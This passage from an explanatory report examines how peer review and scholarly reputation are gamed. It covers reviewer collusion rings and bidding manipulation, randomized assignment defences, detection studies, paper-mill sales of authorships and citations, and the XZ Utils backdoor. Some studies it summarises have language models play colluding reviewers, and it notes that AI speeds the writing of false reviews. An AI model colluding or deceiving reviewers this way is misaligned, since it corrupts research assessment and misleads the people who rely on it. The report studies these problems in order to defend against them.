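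The framework is voluntary, as Northover makes clear in *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, and progress has been slow. In April 2026, Lloyd wrote that relatively little had changed. Many smaller publishers use submission systems provided by a few large companies and can't upgrade them on their own.

### Proving that someone is one distinct person

Shah and colleagues also call for better verification in the longer term by "social and cryptographic means". One cryptographic idea is a credential that proves its holder is a distinct person without revealing their name. An issuer, such as a government, would check each person once and give them a single credential. The holder could then prove to a website that they have a credential and have not already used it to open an account there, but different websites could not link the holder's accounts.

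Such a credential would have made it very hard for Chen to run several accounts. It would also stop a researcher from holding both an author account and a false reviewer account on the same platform, unless someone lent or sold them another credential. The price of an extra account would then depend on what people charge for their credentials, which could be quite low if they have no other use for them.

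The scheme would exclude people no issuer can check, including some refugees and citizens of countries that don't take part. It wouldn't stop people from using stolen names either, because someone with a single account could still claim another researcher's publications. A venue would also have to link each account to its holder's papers. Even then, two real reviewers with one account each could agree to favour each other's work.

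## Reviewers who trade favours at computer science conferences

Two researchers who trade favourable reviews can use their real names, so they pass every identity check. Their main difficulty is getting assigned each other's papers, because the conference decides who reviews what.

### How software matches papers with reviewers

Software assigns the papers to reviewers, since nobody can match 20,000 papers by hand. It computes a similarity score for every reviewer and paper to estimate how well they fit. The score usually combines the reviewer's bid with text similarity, which measures how closely the paper resembles the reviewer's own publications. The software then looks for the assignment with the highest total similarity. Every paper must get enough reviewers, no reviewer may get too many papers, and nobody may review a paper with which they have declared a conflict of interest, for example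 because they work with its author.

Bids can strongly affect which reviewers get a paper. In the first round of its 2026 conference, the AI association AAAI matched 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software raised a text score between 0 and 1 to a power set by the bid: 0.25 for "eager", 0.4 for "willing", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". An eager reviewer with a text score of 0.3 got about 0.74, ahead of someone with a text score of 0.7 who hadn't bid. Reviewers can bid freely, and nobody checks whether their interest is real.

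### From private rings to public adverts

In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Michael Littman described a collusion ring that program chairs had uncovered at an AI conference. The members told one another the titles of their submissions, which were supposed to be anonymous. They hid their conflicts of interest and bid on each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. They then wrote glowing reviews and may have lobbied area chairs privately. Some threatened honest reviewers by email.

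Littman withheld the conference's name, so outsiders can't check the details. But according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’*, three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of such practices, and many more scholars contacted Littman after the article appeared. Littman wrote partly to encourage people to get out of collusion rings that senior researchers had trapped them in.

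Colluders usually need to act before the conference assigns papers, because reviewers' names are secret afterwards. On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it in about an hour, but somebody had already copied the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers and circulated them. ICLR received reports of attempted collusion, and found that third parties had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

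ICLR froze the discussions, gave every paper a new area chair and restored the reviews and scores to their state before the bug appeared. The rollback also erased three weeks of honest revisions. ICLR banned members of its community who had colluded or harassed others, and rejected their papers. Its later retrospective noted that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the response had worked. This is weak evidence, because collusion on even a few hundred of the 13,763 papers it decided on might not have shown up in the overall pattern.

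ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that the leak had a very minor impact, because reviewers had already finished nearly all their reviews and had few left to trade.

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) reproduces public posts in which reviewers invite strangers to bid on each other's papers at a named conference and give each other high scores. Strangers have no joint papers or shared employer, so checks for conflicts of interest don't detect the arrangement.

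In August AAAI (2026) told its community that it had evidence of reviewers trading favours. Its main concern was the 2-cycle, in which two authors each review the other's paper. For its 2027 conference, AAAI forbids 2-cycles that result from mutual bids during the main assignment runs, heavily penalises those that arise without bids, and audits the reviews in any that remain. Offenders risk anything from rejection of their papers to bans of several years. Three people can still get around the ban by reviewing one another in a circle.

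### A ceiling on every match

A more general defence is to make the assignment partly random. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, limit the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper, however cleverly the reviewer bids. For a reviewer *r* and a paper *p*, the method uses these quantities:

- S(*r*,*p*) is the similarity score of the pair.
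- *k* is the largest number of papers a reviewer may receive.
- *ℓ* is the number of reviewers each paper needs.
- *q* is the ceiling on the probability of any match.
- F(*r*,*p*) is the probability that *r* reviews *p*, which the software has to choose.

The software chooses the probabilities that maximise the expected total similarity,

sum over all *r* and *p* of S(*r*,*p*) × F(*r*,*p*),

under three constraints:

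- Each F(*r*,*p*) lies between 0 and *q*.
- For each reviewer, the probabilities across all papers add up to at most *k*.
- For each paper, the probabilities across all reviewers add up to exactly *ℓ*.

With *q* = 1, this is the ordinary method. Organisers can also set a separate ceiling for each pair, such as a lower one for a reviewer who used to work with the author.

Suppose there are two papers, each needing one reviewer, and three reviewers who can take one paper each. Their similarity scores are:

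| Reviewer | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cal | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The ordinary method gives paper 1 to Ana and paper 2 to Ben, for a total of 1.7. Suppose Cal makes a deal with the author of paper 1 and bids on it, which doubles Cal's score for that paper to 1.0. Giving paper 1 to Cal and paper 2 to Ben now totals 1.8, so Cal is certain to get paper 1.

With *q* = 0.5, each paper needs at least two possible reviewers. The best solution splits paper 1 equally between Cal and Ana, and paper 2 equally between Ben and Cal. The expected total is 0.5 × (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) = 1.65, and Cal's chance of getting paper 1 falls from 100% to 50%.

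The software must then turn these probabilities into an assignment. Tossing a separate coin for each paper would give Cal both papers a quarter of the time, which breaks the limit of one, so the software uses a single toss for both. On heads, Cal reviews paper 1 and Ben reviews paper 2. On tails, Ana reviews paper 1 and Cal reviews paper 2. For a whole conference, the software repeatedly shifts probability around a loop of linked reviewers and papers until every probability is 0 or 1. It chooses the direction of each shift at random, with odds that keep each reviewer's overall chance of getting each paper the same as it was originally.

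The ceiling makes the assignment worse when everyone is honest. If Cal had not bid, it would have lowered the expected total from 1.7 to 1.45, because weaker matches would have replaced strong ones half the time. When Cal cheats, the ceiling raises the expected total from 1.3 to 1.4, judged by the scores before Cal's bid.

A real conference has many more good reviewers per paper, so the ceiling reduces the quality of matches less. Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on scores reconstructed from ICLR 2018, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. When they capped each reviewer's chance of getting any given paper at 0.5, the assignment kept 90.8% of the best possible similarity. They also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid only on one target paper. Under the ordinary method, the reviewer with the eighth-highest text similarity never got the paper without bidding, but always got it by bidding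 dishonestly. The hundredth-ranked reviewer got it by bidding dishonestly more than a quarter of the time. The ceiling limited every dishonest reviewer's chance to 50%.

### What the ceiling leaves open

Even with a limit of 50%, an author who tries the same trick at three conferences has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit also applies separately to each pair of reviewer and paper, so if a paper needs three reviewers and six members of a ring all reach 50%, the ring could fill all three places. Jecmen and colleagues can prevent reviewers from the same institution from sharing a paper, with almost no loss of similarity, but that doesn't help against strangers who met in a chat group. Their method also doesn't affect what colluders write once they have the paper.

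*A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI's 2026 conference combined a ceiling with more specific rules. One rule applies a penalty when two reviewers have bid on each other's papers. The penalty grows with the square of the sum of their probabilities of reviewing each other. If each has a 50% chance of reviewing the other, the penalty is four times as large as when one has a 50% chance and the other has none. The software also discourages assigning past co-authors to the same paper and favours reviewers from different regions.

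Cui and colleagues report that in the first round, this method kept 97.2% of the quality of the previous year's method and cut mutual-bid 2-cycles from 950 to none. When they removed only the 2-cycle penalty in a test, 197 cycles returned, so the random element alone did not prevent them. Most of the original 950 may well have been innocent.

Colluders can also manipulate the text score. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2025) showed in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* that this works even without bidding. Reviewers can trim their public publication lists to resemble a partner's topic, and authors can add background sentences similar to the intended reviewer's work. In Xing and Brian's simulation of a conference with 6,000 papers, a colluder had a 0.3% chance of getting the target paper without bidding, 31% with a bid, and 86% with a bid and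 a manipulated text score. A ceiling still applies in these cases, regardless of how the high score was produced.

Randomness may also make colluders trust each other less. Xing and Brian model two strangers who have agreed to trade good reviews. Once one has the other's paper to review, writing a dishonest review takes effort and risks punishment, while the reward depends on what the partner does with a different paper. Each is therefore better off reviewing honestly, and a pair who deal only once should never reach an agreement. Deals survive because authors see their reviews, deadlines recur every few months, and members of a chat group remember who broke a promise.

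Bids are secret, however, so if a partner never gets the paper, the group can't tell whether they bid and lost or didn't bid. Suppose the group expels anyone who fails three times in a row. If collusive bids succeed 86% of the time, a loyal member has about a 0.3% chance of failing three times running. If success is capped at 50%, that chance is at least 12.5%, so the group must either expel loyal members or tolerate freeloaders. This result is theoretical, and close friends could trust each other without monitoring.

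AI helps colluders because it makes a convincing false review quicker to write. In Xing and Brian's model, 68% of people could sustain a deal when they wrote the reviews by hand, and 92% could with AI help. The share rose to 95% if the reviewed paper's authors drafted the review. The figures depend on assumed costs, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

### Why rings are hard to detect

If organisers could identify the colluders, they could punish them without changing everyone else's assignments. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) planted artificial rings in two sets of conference bids, one real and one partly synthetic. They ran algorithms that look for groups whose members bid on each other's papers unusually often.

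Even when 10 colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the group flagged by the best algorithm overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. The overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either, so flagging 10 people of whom five are guilty would score 33%. Rings that no algorithm detected still got a member assigned to review up to 30% of their papers in one dataset and 24% in the other.

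Rings of reviewers who trade favours are hard to detect from their bids because honest specialists in the same narrow topic also bid on each other's papers, which are the ones they understand and want to read. Jecmen and colleagues found many honest groups whose bidding was as dense as that of a small ring. An accusation based on dense bidding could ruin an innocent person's reputation.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CABAL*, simulated a conference in which language models played 140 reviewers of 100 papers. They ran it with honest reviewers and again with small rings of colluding reviewers whose expertise overlapped. With honest reviewers, 28–30% of the target papers went to at least one of the reviewers the ring intended. Collusion raised this to 72–77%. Colluders scored these papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did. One detector caught 16 of the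 18 colluders but flagged 89 reviewers in all. Another, which considered only the strongest bids, flagged about four reviewers, roughly three of them colluders, and missed the other colluders.

Xing and Brian got similarly poor results with four kinds of detector. Their best F1 score, a measure that combines accuracy and coverage, was 0.322. That corresponds to catching about 170 of 450 colluders while flagging about 430 honest reviewers. In the simulation, collusion displaced 70 honest papers but hardly changed the average quality of accepted papers, so overall statistics wouldn't reveal the problem either.

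Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, look at scores instead of bids. They remove a suspected group's reviews, recalculate which papers would get in, and check whether the group's own papers lose more than they would if a random group of the same size were removed. The method detected artificial rings that they had added to ICLR 2021 data, but it needs an honest majority of reviewers. The comparison with a random group is also questionable, because honest specialists who admire the same kind of work probably favour each other's papers more than random reviewers do, and so could be flagged too.

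### Limiting the author's choice of voucher

Under the proposal to let established authors vouch for flagged papers, the submitting author picks the voucher. A member of a ring can therefore always choose a partner, as if *q* were 1. The submitting author also knows the voucher's name from the start, so vouchers are as exposed to bribes and pressure as ICLR's reviewers were after the leak.

The venue could ask a second established researcher in the field, chosen at random and anonymous to the author, to approve the paper as well. Choosing at random among vouchers the author nominates would achieve little, because a colluder would nominate only colluders.

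In the earlier example with corrupt vouching, 1,120 sound papers and 1,920 bad ones received a vouch, so only 37% of the released papers were sound. If the second reader approved 60% of the sound papers and 10% of the bad ones, regardless of who gave the first vouch, the server would release 672 sound papers and 192 bad ones, and 78% of the released papers would be sound. The likelihood ratio would rise from 2.3 to 14.

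This would keep out another 448 sound papers, and somebody would have to read the 3,040 papers that had found a first voucher. At ten minutes each, that would take about 500 hours, compared with about 1,300 for moderators to read all the flagged papers. Strangers also have little reason to answer such requests, so a venue could make occasional reading a condition of submitting, as some conferences already do with reviewing.

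A venue could also bar people from vouching for anyone who had recently vouched for them. This would be easier to enforce than AAAI's rule, because a server has a record of every vouch, whereas a conference has to infer a deal from bids. It would inconvenience small specialities, and three people could still avoid it by vouching in a circle.

A randomly chosen reader can't fully replace a supervisor, who may know that a student really ran the experiment. A stranger can't tell that from the manuscript. But for an author with no supervisor or senior friend, the venue could skip the first vouch and pick two readers at random instead, so that a lack of contacts would no longer keep a sound paper out.

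## Paper mills that buy editors, authorships and citations

A paper mill can pay any editor or reviewer who will take the money, whereas two reviewers can trade favours only if each has something the other wants. Mills also sell authorships and citations to people who want to look more accomplished than they are.

### Editors who handled too many retracted papers

In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for corrupt editors at PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal that names the editor who handled each paper. The journal had retracted 702 of the 276,956 papers it had published since 2006, or about one in 400. They checked whether any of its 18,329 editors had accepted more of the later retracted papers than chance would explain.

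Richardson and colleagues took the journal's retraction rate in each year and calculated how likely each editor's number of retractions would be if retractions fell on papers at random. For example, if an editor has accepted 100 papers, each with a one-in-400 chance of retraction, the chance of five or more retractions is about six in a million. Among thousands of editors, a few will have unusual totals by luck, so they set the threshold to keep false alarms to about 5% of the editors they flagged. They flagged 22, of whom perhaps one was just unlucky.

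They ran the same test on papers that had drawn comments on PubPeer, a website where readers mostly report problems with published work, and flagged 33 editors. They also looked for authors whose papers went to flagged editors unusually often. In all, they identified 45 editors, or 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers and 30.2% of its retracted ones. PLOS ONE had retracted about 6% of the papers these editors handled, compared with 0.2% of the rest. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted.

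These figures probably overstate the concentration. Richardson and colleagues chose many of the editors for their high number of retractions. A journal that suspects an editor will also recheck that editor's other papers, while bad papers handled by other editors may go unnoticed. The ties between the editors are harder to explain this way. One group, with members in four countries, served between 2020 and 2023 and sent most of their own submissions to one another. PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of the papers the group accepted, with nearly identical notices.

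PLOS ONE supposedly assigns editors at random, but it lets authors recommend one and has trouble recruiting editors for most papers. An author who recommends a friend therefore has a fair chance of getting that friend as editor. Richardson and colleagues cannot tell whether anyone was paid. Some of these editors may have worked for mills, and others may only have been helping people they knew.

### Moving from journal to journal

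If mills place papers through friendly editors, papers from the same mill should appear in batches. Richardson and colleagues tested this on 2,213 papers that PubPeer users had reported for sharing images with other papers. Papers that shared images strongly tended to come from the same publishers in the same years, as predicted. Publishers had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213 papers.

Richardson and colleagues also followed a business, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), whose website lists journals in which it can guarantee publication. Archived copies of the site list 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024, with 188 different titles over the whole period. Seventeen of these are suspected "hijacked" journals, meaning a mill has taken complete control of a once-legitimate title. One journal about HIV/AIDS care published an article on roasting hazelnuts.

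ARDA's customers mostly want journals covered by the Scopus or Web of Science databases, because many employers count only papers in those. Of the 39 Scopus journals on ARDA's list in 2020, Scopus later dropped 13, or 33%, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. In May 2021 ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its site and then added new ones. A journal that loses its place in a database is therefore useless to a mill, but the mill can switch to another in a few weeks, while honest authors cannot move the papers they have already published in the old one.

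The number of suspected mill papers has doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers doubles every 15 years. Richardson and colleagues estimated the first rate from 32,786 papers that specialists had flagged, for example for "tortured phrases", the strange synonyms that software produces when someone uses it to disguise copied text. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the growth may come from people looking harder. Specialists also agree that they have missed most mill papers, so the true growth rate is uncertain.

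### Guest editors at Hindawi

The best-documented case of paper mills gaining control of editors is at Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in January 2021 for about $300 million. Hindawi published many special issues, collections of papers on one theme. Until October 2022 it mostly let researchers volunteer as guest editors. A guest editor proposed the theme, helped to find the papers and oversaw their review, so a mill needed only one guest editor to control a whole issue.

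In a white paper, Hindawi (2023) describes how paper mills used guest editors. A mill would pay a real researcher to become a guest editor, or invent or steal an identity for the role. It proposed a theme broad enough to fit almost any paper, then submitted its manuscripts, with false or bribed reviewers ready to approve them. While the papers were under review, the mill might sell places on their author lists. Some researchers with genuine papers also paid for quick acceptance.

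The journals grew very fast. Hindawi's *Computational and Mathematical Methods in Medicine* published 225 papers in 2020 and 1,488 in 2022 up to 12 October. Wise (2022), a Cambridge researcher who investigates fraudulent papers, attributes this growth to mills. In Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022), Wise argues that publishers should treat a tenfold rise in a journal's output as a red flag. That is good advice, but Hindawi charged authors for each published paper, so it had a financial reason to welcome growth.

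In September 2022 Hindawi decided to retract 511 papers from 16 journals. According to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022), Hindawi's staff had found duplicated text in reviews, reviewers who answered extremely quickly and a few people who wrote a great many reviews. The blogger jamesclaims, in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, complains that Wiley took 20 months after buying Hindawi to notice the problem, although mills had already hit other publishers' special issues in the same way.

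Hindawi then stopped publishing special issues for a time and rechecked thousands of papers. At least two people assessed each one, and a third settled any disagreement. They looked for six kinds of evidence, including incoherent text, irrelevant citations, topics outside the journal's scope and compromised reviews. Software combined their answers into a score, and Hindawi retracted every paper that scored above a set threshold.

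By December 2023, Hindawi had retracted more than 8,000 papers that year, more than all publishers combined had retracted in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Wiley estimated the lost revenue at $35–40 million and decided to drop the Hindawi name. Retractions eventually reached nearly 11,000, and 19 journals closed, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*.

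Honest authors suffered too. According to a George Washington University blog post, the company that runs Web of Science removed 19 Hindawi journals from the index in March 2023, and those journals had published half of Hindawi's articles in 2022. Anyone who had published sound work in them now had a paper in a discredited journal.

Hindawi sent several hundred guest editors letters barring them from editing or publishing in its journals, but they can still work for other publishers that haven't heard about the ban. Hindawi also found that many of the people who abused its special issues already had publication records and profiles elsewhere, so a check of their past work would have counted in their favour.

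Databases that recommend reviewers had a similar weakness. Hindawi found ring members deeply embedded in them, and notes that these databases often rank reviewers by how many reviews they have done. By that measure, someone who submits 50 copied reviews would rank above a careful reviewer who has written five. Because many publishers use the same databases, one false record can mislead all of them.

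### What an authorship costs

*BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collects 18,710 advertisements from seven mills, which apparently operate from India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The advertisements date from March 2020 to April 2026, and 15,839 include a price, which Richardson and colleagues converted to US dollars at historical exchange rates. They exported three mills' messages from public Telegram channels and saved copies of the other four mills' websites, some on several dates.

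The Russian mill found out that Richardson and colleagues were watching it and added 17,763 fake contracts to its website, with titles derived from published papers. The researchers could exclude these because each had a price of zero and no working purchase button. Decoys with believable prices would have been harder to detect.

Customers can choose their place on the author list, and first place usually costs most.

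| Place on the author list | Slots with a price | Median price | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,206 | $788 | $57 | $5,631 |
| Second | 4,376 | $676 | $54 | $5,068 |
| Third | 4,397 | $570 | $48 | $4,505 |
| Fourth | 2,995 | $560 | $42 | $3,379 |
| Fifth | 1,618 | $420 | $36 | $1,800 |

The medians are a poor guide to prices in any one country, because the Russian mill accounts for about half of the slots and has the highest prices, while the Indian mill charges less than $150 for any place on an article. Richardson and colleagues suspect that prices follow the incomes of each mill's customers.

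About 64% of the advertisements mention Scopus, and 27% mention Web of Science. Four of the seven mills never name the target journal, but they often give its rank or the database that covers it. Their customers evidently care more about how an employer will count the paper than about where it appears. The Indian mill also sells places on textbooks and patents, and it has twice advertised a "national" award. In Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot*, Richardson concludes that mills will sell whatever can improve someone's reputation.

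These prices also limit what a mill can pay an editor. A mill that sold five slots on a paper at the median prices would take in about $3,000. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation in which a mill offered an editor $3,000 for every paper accepted. That would use up all the revenue at median prices, so the mill must have had wealthier customers or sold more slots. A mill could pay much less for a vouch. In the earlier example, where selling a vouch was worthwhile at any price above $500, it could offer $600 and keep four fifths of the $3,000.

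### What an advertisement does not prove

An advertisement gives an asking price, which some buyers may have bargained down. It doesn't prove that anyone bought the slot, that a journal published the paper, or that the journal named in it had a corrupt editor. A mill can falsely claim to have a deal with a famous publisher. Papers often come out in a different journal from the one advertised, and mills change the text to protect their customers.

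Mills copy titles from existing papers, so a matching title is stronger evidence when the advertisement came first. In March 2024 the Iraqi mill offered author places for $350 to $600 on a paper about solar energy storage, which it said had already passed revision at *Energy Systems*, a Springer Nature journal. Six months later the journal published a paper with exactly the advertised title. This is strong evidence that the advertisement was real, but it doesn't identify which of the authors, if any, paid.

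Richardson and colleagues picked sources that were easy to collect, mostly with text in English, rather than sampling mills systematically. They ignored advertisements in images and videos. Richardson told Retraction Watch that the data leave out mills in Iran and China, which are among the biggest. The prices are therefore examples of what a purchase can cost, and can't be used to estimate the size of the whole market.

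### Citations for an invented scientist

A record also needs citations, and people have been faking those since well before chatbots. In 2010 the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé invented a researcher called Ike Antkare. He used SCIgen, a program that generates nonsense computer science papers, to produce roughly 100 that cited one another. He then put them online where Google Scholar, Google's free academic search engine, would find them and count their citations. Antkare soon had an h-index of 94, higher than Albert Einstein's.

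The h-index is the largest number *h* for which an author has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Authors can easily inflate it by writing papers that cite one another. If someone writes *n* papers and each cites all the others, every paper has *n* − 1 citations and the h-index is *n* − 1. A hundred such papers give an h-index of 99 with no citations from any other paper.

*Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (Delgado López-Cózar, 2012) describes a similar test that raised real researchers' citation counts. Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues at the University of Granada wrote false papers under the name of a non-existent author, MA Pantani-Contador, citing everything their research group had published. They posted the papers on a personal web page, and Google Scholar added them within a month. Delgado López-Cózar's count rose from 862 citations to 1,297.

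The trick still worked eleven years later. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write 20 papers about fake news for an invented author at an invented university. The papers cited only the invented author's own work, and Google Scholar even counted citations to some papers that did not exist. The author's profile reached 380 citations and an h-index of 19, the same as if each of the 20 papers had cited the other 19. The invented author became the 36th most cited person on the site among those who listed fake news as an interest.

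Authorea, OSF and ResearchGate let the invented author upload the papers. Authorea deleted them two weeks later, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations. arXiv was the only server that kept the author out, because it required an address at a credible institution or an endorsement. An invented person with no contacts can't easily get either, but a paying customer with a real university job would have had less trouble.

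Ibrahim and colleagues then bought citations through a website selling an "H-index & Citations Booster". They had traced the site from a ResearchGate account that hosted papers full of citations to one suspicious author. Over WhatsApp, the vendor offered 50 citations for $300 or 100 for $500. The researchers bought 50 and chose ten of the invented author's papers to receive them. Four papers containing the citations appeared 33 days after the purchase, and a fifth appeared after 40 days.

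Each of the five papers contained ten of the 50 citations. Four of them appeared one after another in a single special issue of a chemistry journal, although they dealt with fake news and politics. Two of the five mentioned none of their listed references in the main text. Ibrahim and colleagues checked the journal's other papers from the first half of 2023 and found 11 authors who had apparently received citations in bulk. This suggests that the trade went well beyond one vendor's sale to them, though the evidence for other sales comes only from citation patterns.

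At these prices, a high h-index is fairly cheap. Someone with *h* uncited papers needs *h*² citations to reach an h-index of *h*, so an index of 10 takes 100 citations and costs $500, and an index of 20 takes 400 and costs about $2,000. People who already have some genuine citations need fewer.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose exposing such purchases with the c²-index, the largest number *n* for which *n* papers each cite a scientist at least *n* times. Bulk buyers score high because the same few papers cite them many times. Five suspicious authors scored from 23 to 45, while 99% of scientists in a large database with at least 100 citations scored 12 or less. To avoid accusing people who are famous for a large body of work, Ibrahim and colleagues multiply the index by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those *n* papers. No Nobel laureate scores above 2 on this adjusted version,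 while four scientists involved in public scandals all scored above 5.

The measure is better at catching people who buy many citations than those who buy few. If a researcher with 100 ordinary citations bought the $300 package, five papers would each cite the researcher ten times, giving an index of 5. Those 50 citations would be a third of the total, so the adjusted score would be about 1.7, within the Nobel laureates' range. A vendor could lower the score further by spreading the citations over more papers. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the publishers' association ALPSP, adds that editors and reviewers working for mills can insert citations into other people's articles, where they look like ordinary citations.

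Google Scholar therefore had the same basic weakness in 2023 that Labbé exposed in 2010. Finding out whether Google has tightened its indexing since then would require a new test. Its citation counts matter to careers. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed staff at ten leading universities, and most respondents said they consider citations when judging candidates. Over 60% of those who did took the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. Only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, so the exact percentage is unreliable.

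### What a bought record can buy

A reputation score that counts papers and citations can be bought, because authorships and citations are both for sale. Suppose a preprint server lets anyone vouch if they have five papers in Scopus journals and an h-index of 5. Five fifth-author slots at the median price cost $2,100, and a package of 50 citations costs $300. A person could spend $2,400 to gain the right to vouch and recover the money by selling four vouches at $600 each.

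Most customers of paper mills wouldn't need to make this calculation, since they buy their records to get a degree, a job or a promotion. The records would also give them the right to vouch at no extra cost, and some would presumably be glad to sell their vouches. Identity checks wouldn't stop them, since they would vouch under their own names.

Raising the requirement to ten papers would double what a cheat pays for authorships, but it would also keep honest researchers out for several more years. A newcomer who writes one paper a year would need ten years to earn a right that a cheat could buy within months.

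If the server instead deducted points for retractions, it would probably miss most suspected mill papers. Publishers had retracted only 28.7% of those in the PNAS study, and Richardson and colleagues project that they will eventually retract only about a quarter. A customer who bought seven papers could thus expect about five never to be retracted. A retraction may also come years after the customer has used the score.

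The score can also be wrong about people who simply succeeded early. *Features and signals in precocious citation impact* notes that a very fast start may belong to one of the best scientists, or to someone who used bought authorships, citation cartels or rogue editors. Their totals look the same, so somebody would have to read the papers to tell them apart, which the score is largely meant to avoid.

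### How publishers have responded

Publishers have spent heavily on this problem. According to STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), some large ones now have research integrity teams of more than 100 people, and one used a new tool to screen over two million submissions in eight or nine months. Publishers check papers on arrival, during review and just before acceptance. The STM Integrity Hub, which has 49 member organisations, lets them compare submissions and spot a manuscript or a suspicious network that no single publisher would notice.

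It is hard to tell how much this has achieved. STM's account draws on interviews with 18 people, nearly all of them from publishers, and includes little data on how many mill papers the screening stops. Estimates of the number of mill papers also differ widely. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* cites an estimate of 2% of all journal submissions, while Richardson and colleagues mention publishers reporting up to one in seven. STM also acknowledges that false positives are still a problem, because staff have to examine every paper the tools flag.

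Evidence from individual cases is mixed. Tim Kersjes of Springer Nature told Retraction Watch that the company intercepts some advertised papers before publication and puts people involved on internal watchlists, which can block them from reviewing and editing. But mills continued to get papers published after the Hindawi scandal. Retraction Watch's *Wiley journal retracts over 200 more papers* describes another Wiley journal that has withdrawn hundreds of papers, all published between 2022 and 2024. The journal's editors had already attributed part of a surge in submissions to mills. Retractions also make the publisher that looks hardest for fraud appear to have the most of it.

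AI may soon make a paper's text a poor way to detect paper mills. Brian Perron, a professor of social work at the University of Michigan, thinks mills are probably already using AI to write the papers while still managing the route to publication themselves. If anyone can produce a passable manuscript for a few dollars, mills will mostly be left selling their access to editors and reviewers.

Hindawi now checks the identity, research experience, publication history and past conduct of people who want to edit special issues. This should stop invented editors and known offenders, but many people who abused the old system had respectable records. Hindawi also advises publishers to consider how much responsibility they give guest editors, which seems more promising. For example, a publisher could pick a second editor at random to approve each acceptance, like the second reader suggested for vouched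 papers, so that a mill wouldn't know in advance whom else to bribe.

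## Vouching in open-source software: XZ Utils and the Vouch tool

Paper mill customers buy a record without doing the work behind it. An attacker can also do good work for years and then exploit the trust it earns. The best-documented example comes from open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change.

Open-source projects face much the same problem as preprint servers. Strangers send in work, and the maintainers who run each project, often unpaid, decide what to accept. On GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, a stranger proposes a change by opening a pull request. A maintainer can then merge the change into the software, ask for revisions or close the request. Someone who contributes well for long enough may become a maintainer, and Robles and German (2026) point out in *Open Source Stewardship Communities* that this process has supplied projects with maintainers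 as well as code.

Trust brings more power in open-source software than at arXiv. An endorsed arXiv author can post papers, but a moderator still checks each one. A trusted programmer may get the right to change the software without anybody's approval.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change in October 2021. More useful changes followed, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

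That April, an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Tan's work was waiting too long. Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes by then. An account named Dennis Ens joined in a month later. Collin explained that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and pointed out that he was unpaid. Ens replied with sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

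Kumar and Ens were probably fake. Their email addresses appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports a widespread belief that somebody created the accounts to bully Collin and then abandoned them.

By the end of December 2022, 14 months after the first contribution, Tan could change the code directly. Tan published a first release in March 2023 and arranged for Google's automated testing service to send its bug reports to Tan. In February 2024 Tan published a release containing a backdoor, which would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. Tan then pressed the organisations that package Linux to adopt the release, with help from several more previously unknown accounts.

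Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident while investigating a half-second delay, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. He warned the Linux distributions on 28 March 2024 and the public a day later. The backdoor had been in circulation for 33 days and had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

### Why a real record gave no protection

Tan's early contributions seem harmless even in hindsight, so a closer look at the record would have found nothing suspicious. A reputation score would have ranked Tan highly, which would have been right if it measured only the quality of past work, but it could not have measured what Tan meant to do later.

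Tan's record also removed the check that might have caught the attack, because a co-maintainer could add code without approval (The Intercept, 2024). Tan gained that right after 14 months of good behaviour and waited another 14 months before using it for the attack.

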